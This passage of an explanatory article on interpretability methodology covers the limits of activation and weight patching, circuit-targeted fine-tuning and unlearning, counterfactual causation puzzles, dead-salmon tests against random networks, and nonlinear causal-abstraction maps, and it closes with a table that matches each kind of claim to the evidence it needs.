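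The method can find only what differs between the two models, so it can't locate a fact stored in both. It also has the usual problem with AND gates. If training had raised both $w_A$ and $w_B$ from 0 to 1, copying either weight alone would restore nothing. A successful patch may show only that the copied weights switch on an ability that the base model already had.

### From "it matters now" to "training should target it"

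Some training methods use localization to decide which weights to update. They find the circuit for a task and freeze all other weights to try to preserve the model's other abilities. This assumes that the components that matter for the task before training will still matter afterward.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They trained the models on a target task while trying to preserve performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and repeatedly searched for the target task's circuit during training. When all weights were free to change, the circuits changed substantially, even on a task about gender that the model already did with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs.

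The researchers then compared three ways of training Mistral-7B on arithmetic. One updated every weight, one updated 800 weight matrices from the initial circuit, and one updated 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLPs. Training the circuit worked better than training every weight, but not substantially better than training the random matrices. Without the random control, they might have credited the circuit with a benefit that came from updating fewer weights.

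Localization has looked more useful for removing knowledge from models. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because such tasks depend mainly on MLPs, whose circuits move less. They compared unlearning a set of biological facts with unlearning induction (continuing repeated patterns). "Forgotten" below is the error rate on the material to be removed, and "retained" is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Weights updated | Biology forgotten | Biology: retained | Induction forgotten | Induction: retained |
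|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random selection | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Initial circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit's advantage over the random selection is larger for biology, as predicted, but it is at most 2 percentage points. Two tasks with differences this small are weak evidence for a general rule about knowledge and skills.

The better evidence that timing matters comes from another experiment on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues first trained all the weights, then used the circuit they found in the trained model to choose which weights to train. This improved performance on arithmetic and OpenBookQA. The method isn't practical yet because it requires a full training run to learn which weights to train. They also found that selecting a larger initial circuit could beat a random selection, perhaps because it included more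 of the components that would matter later.

### From "the output depends on it" to "it is the cause"

Most patching experiments rely on a counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's version, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. So a positive patching result can identify a cause, but a null result can't rule one out. Mueller describes three ways that looking for dependence can mislead researchers.

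Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it alone, so the breaking doesn't depend on either throw. This problem, called overdetermination, also arises in a network when either of two components is enough to produce an effect (an OR pair).

In a case of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Backup heads are like Billy's throw, since they can produce the effect when the main component doesn't. Mueller expects ablation to find the main component but miss the backup. This holds in language models because backups usually compensate only partly for the ablated component. If they compensated fully, ablating the main component wouldn't change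 the output, so ablation would miss it too.

**Non-transitivity.** The earlier example of the boulder and the hiker shows that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without C depending on A. Mueller gives a related case from how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. Researchers had found a circuit in which a layer-3 feature promotes the next number, but the circuit didn't show what activated that feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of on the output and found a chain in which layer 0 detects particular numbers, layer 1 detects lists of numbers, and layer 2 detects increasing sequences. The original search had missed these features because it kept only components whose effect on the output passed a threshold.

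Dependence does carry through a chain if the middle step is a bottleneck that every route passes through, and the first step can set the middle step to any of its possible values. A whole residual stream can be a bottleneck between layers, but single heads and neurons rarely are. Patching small units therefore gives less complete causal chains, although small units are easier to interpret.

Mueller argues that these puzzles about all-or-nothing events apply to networks, even though effects in a network come in degrees, because researchers usually apply a cutoff to decide which components belong in a circuit. But Mueller also wrote in 2024 that no one had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in networks usually add up, so each one can be detected. The later search for logic gates in GPT-2 small gave the concern some empirical support by finding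 connections that behave like OR gates on average.

Mueller still considers counterfactual methods the most practical choice, because researchers can intervene on a network freely. The remedy for their limitations is to use more varied interventions: activate components that are normally inactive as well as removing active ones, patch sets of components, and sometimes measure effects inside the model.

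### From "it passes the test" to "it is the mechanism"

Even correct causal measurements may fit several explanations. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the effect of patching a component is identifiable, but whether that component is *the* location of a mechanism generally is not.

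The paper illustrates this with a network in which A and B both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is $A \text{ OR } B$. If a circuit is tested by setting everything outside it to 0, then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's output exactly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves both {A} and {B}, which are the same size and play the same role in the network.

Further interventions distinguish the candidate circuits. If $X$ is 0 and the researchers set A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} fails this test because it excludes A and predicts 0. {A} fails in the same way when they set B to 1, which leaves only {A, B}. Adding tests can only remove circuits from the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, however, no one knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidates.

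*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced each network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed interchange intervention tests, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network. Larger networks offer more candidates, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to remove this ambiguity.

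### The dead salmon test

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

The equivalent for AI is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still finds a mechanism, a similar finding in a trained network means little. Suppose that the method scores $T$ on the trained network, and that $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as high. Then

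$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

When this test was applied to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. The words themselves reveal much of the sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

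Interventions can also fail the test if they involve enough training, as Makelov and colleagues found when they patched a subspace of an MLP whose weights were random. A trained network can pass the test by differing from every random one and still allow several explanations.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables by rotating a network's activations. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, which *Parasite Features* (2026) defines as a learned, reversible function that exposes the variables a representation encodes. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this map to be a rotation, or even linear.

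Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
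- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The map itself performs the computation that the experiment attributes to the network. Roughly, it can identify the input from the activation, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can convert the result into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

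Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible maps can also do this in practice. Their algorithm for IOI had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even when the models had random weights. Checking first that a model can do the task would exclude the random models, but the theorem applies to models that can do it.

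Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, the claim that an object performs a particular computation becomes trivial. Many hoped to prevent this by requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the theorem as a new version of their challenge.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that their accuracy reflected something the model had learned. However, Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally, and there is evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly.

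A second reply is to require that the map generalize to new data. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. A map that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorized them, so testing on new names is a simple and effective safeguard.

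Researchers also disagree about what an explanation is for. A realist holds that the network implements one particular algorithm, while a pragmatist accepts any explanation that helps predict or control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favors the pragmatic view but argues that realists need identifiability even more, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm if the evidence fits several. When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one.

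### Matching evidence to claims

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. For each claim, the table lists the evidence that would support it in addition to a successful patch.

| Claim | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| This activation affects this output on these prompts | None |
| It does so across the task | Similar effects on new prompts, including new templates |
| Training put this ability in these weights | Weight patches between models with and without the ability, compared with patches to other weights |
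| Training should update these weights | Better results than with an equal number of random weights |
| No other component can produce the behavior | Joint patches in both directions, repeated after removing the components already found |
| The model implements this algorithm | Correct predictions where rival algorithms disagree, on inputs withheld from the search, using a method that fails on random networks |

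The last two claims remain provisional even with this evidence, because no one can test every set of components or every alternative algorithm in a large model.
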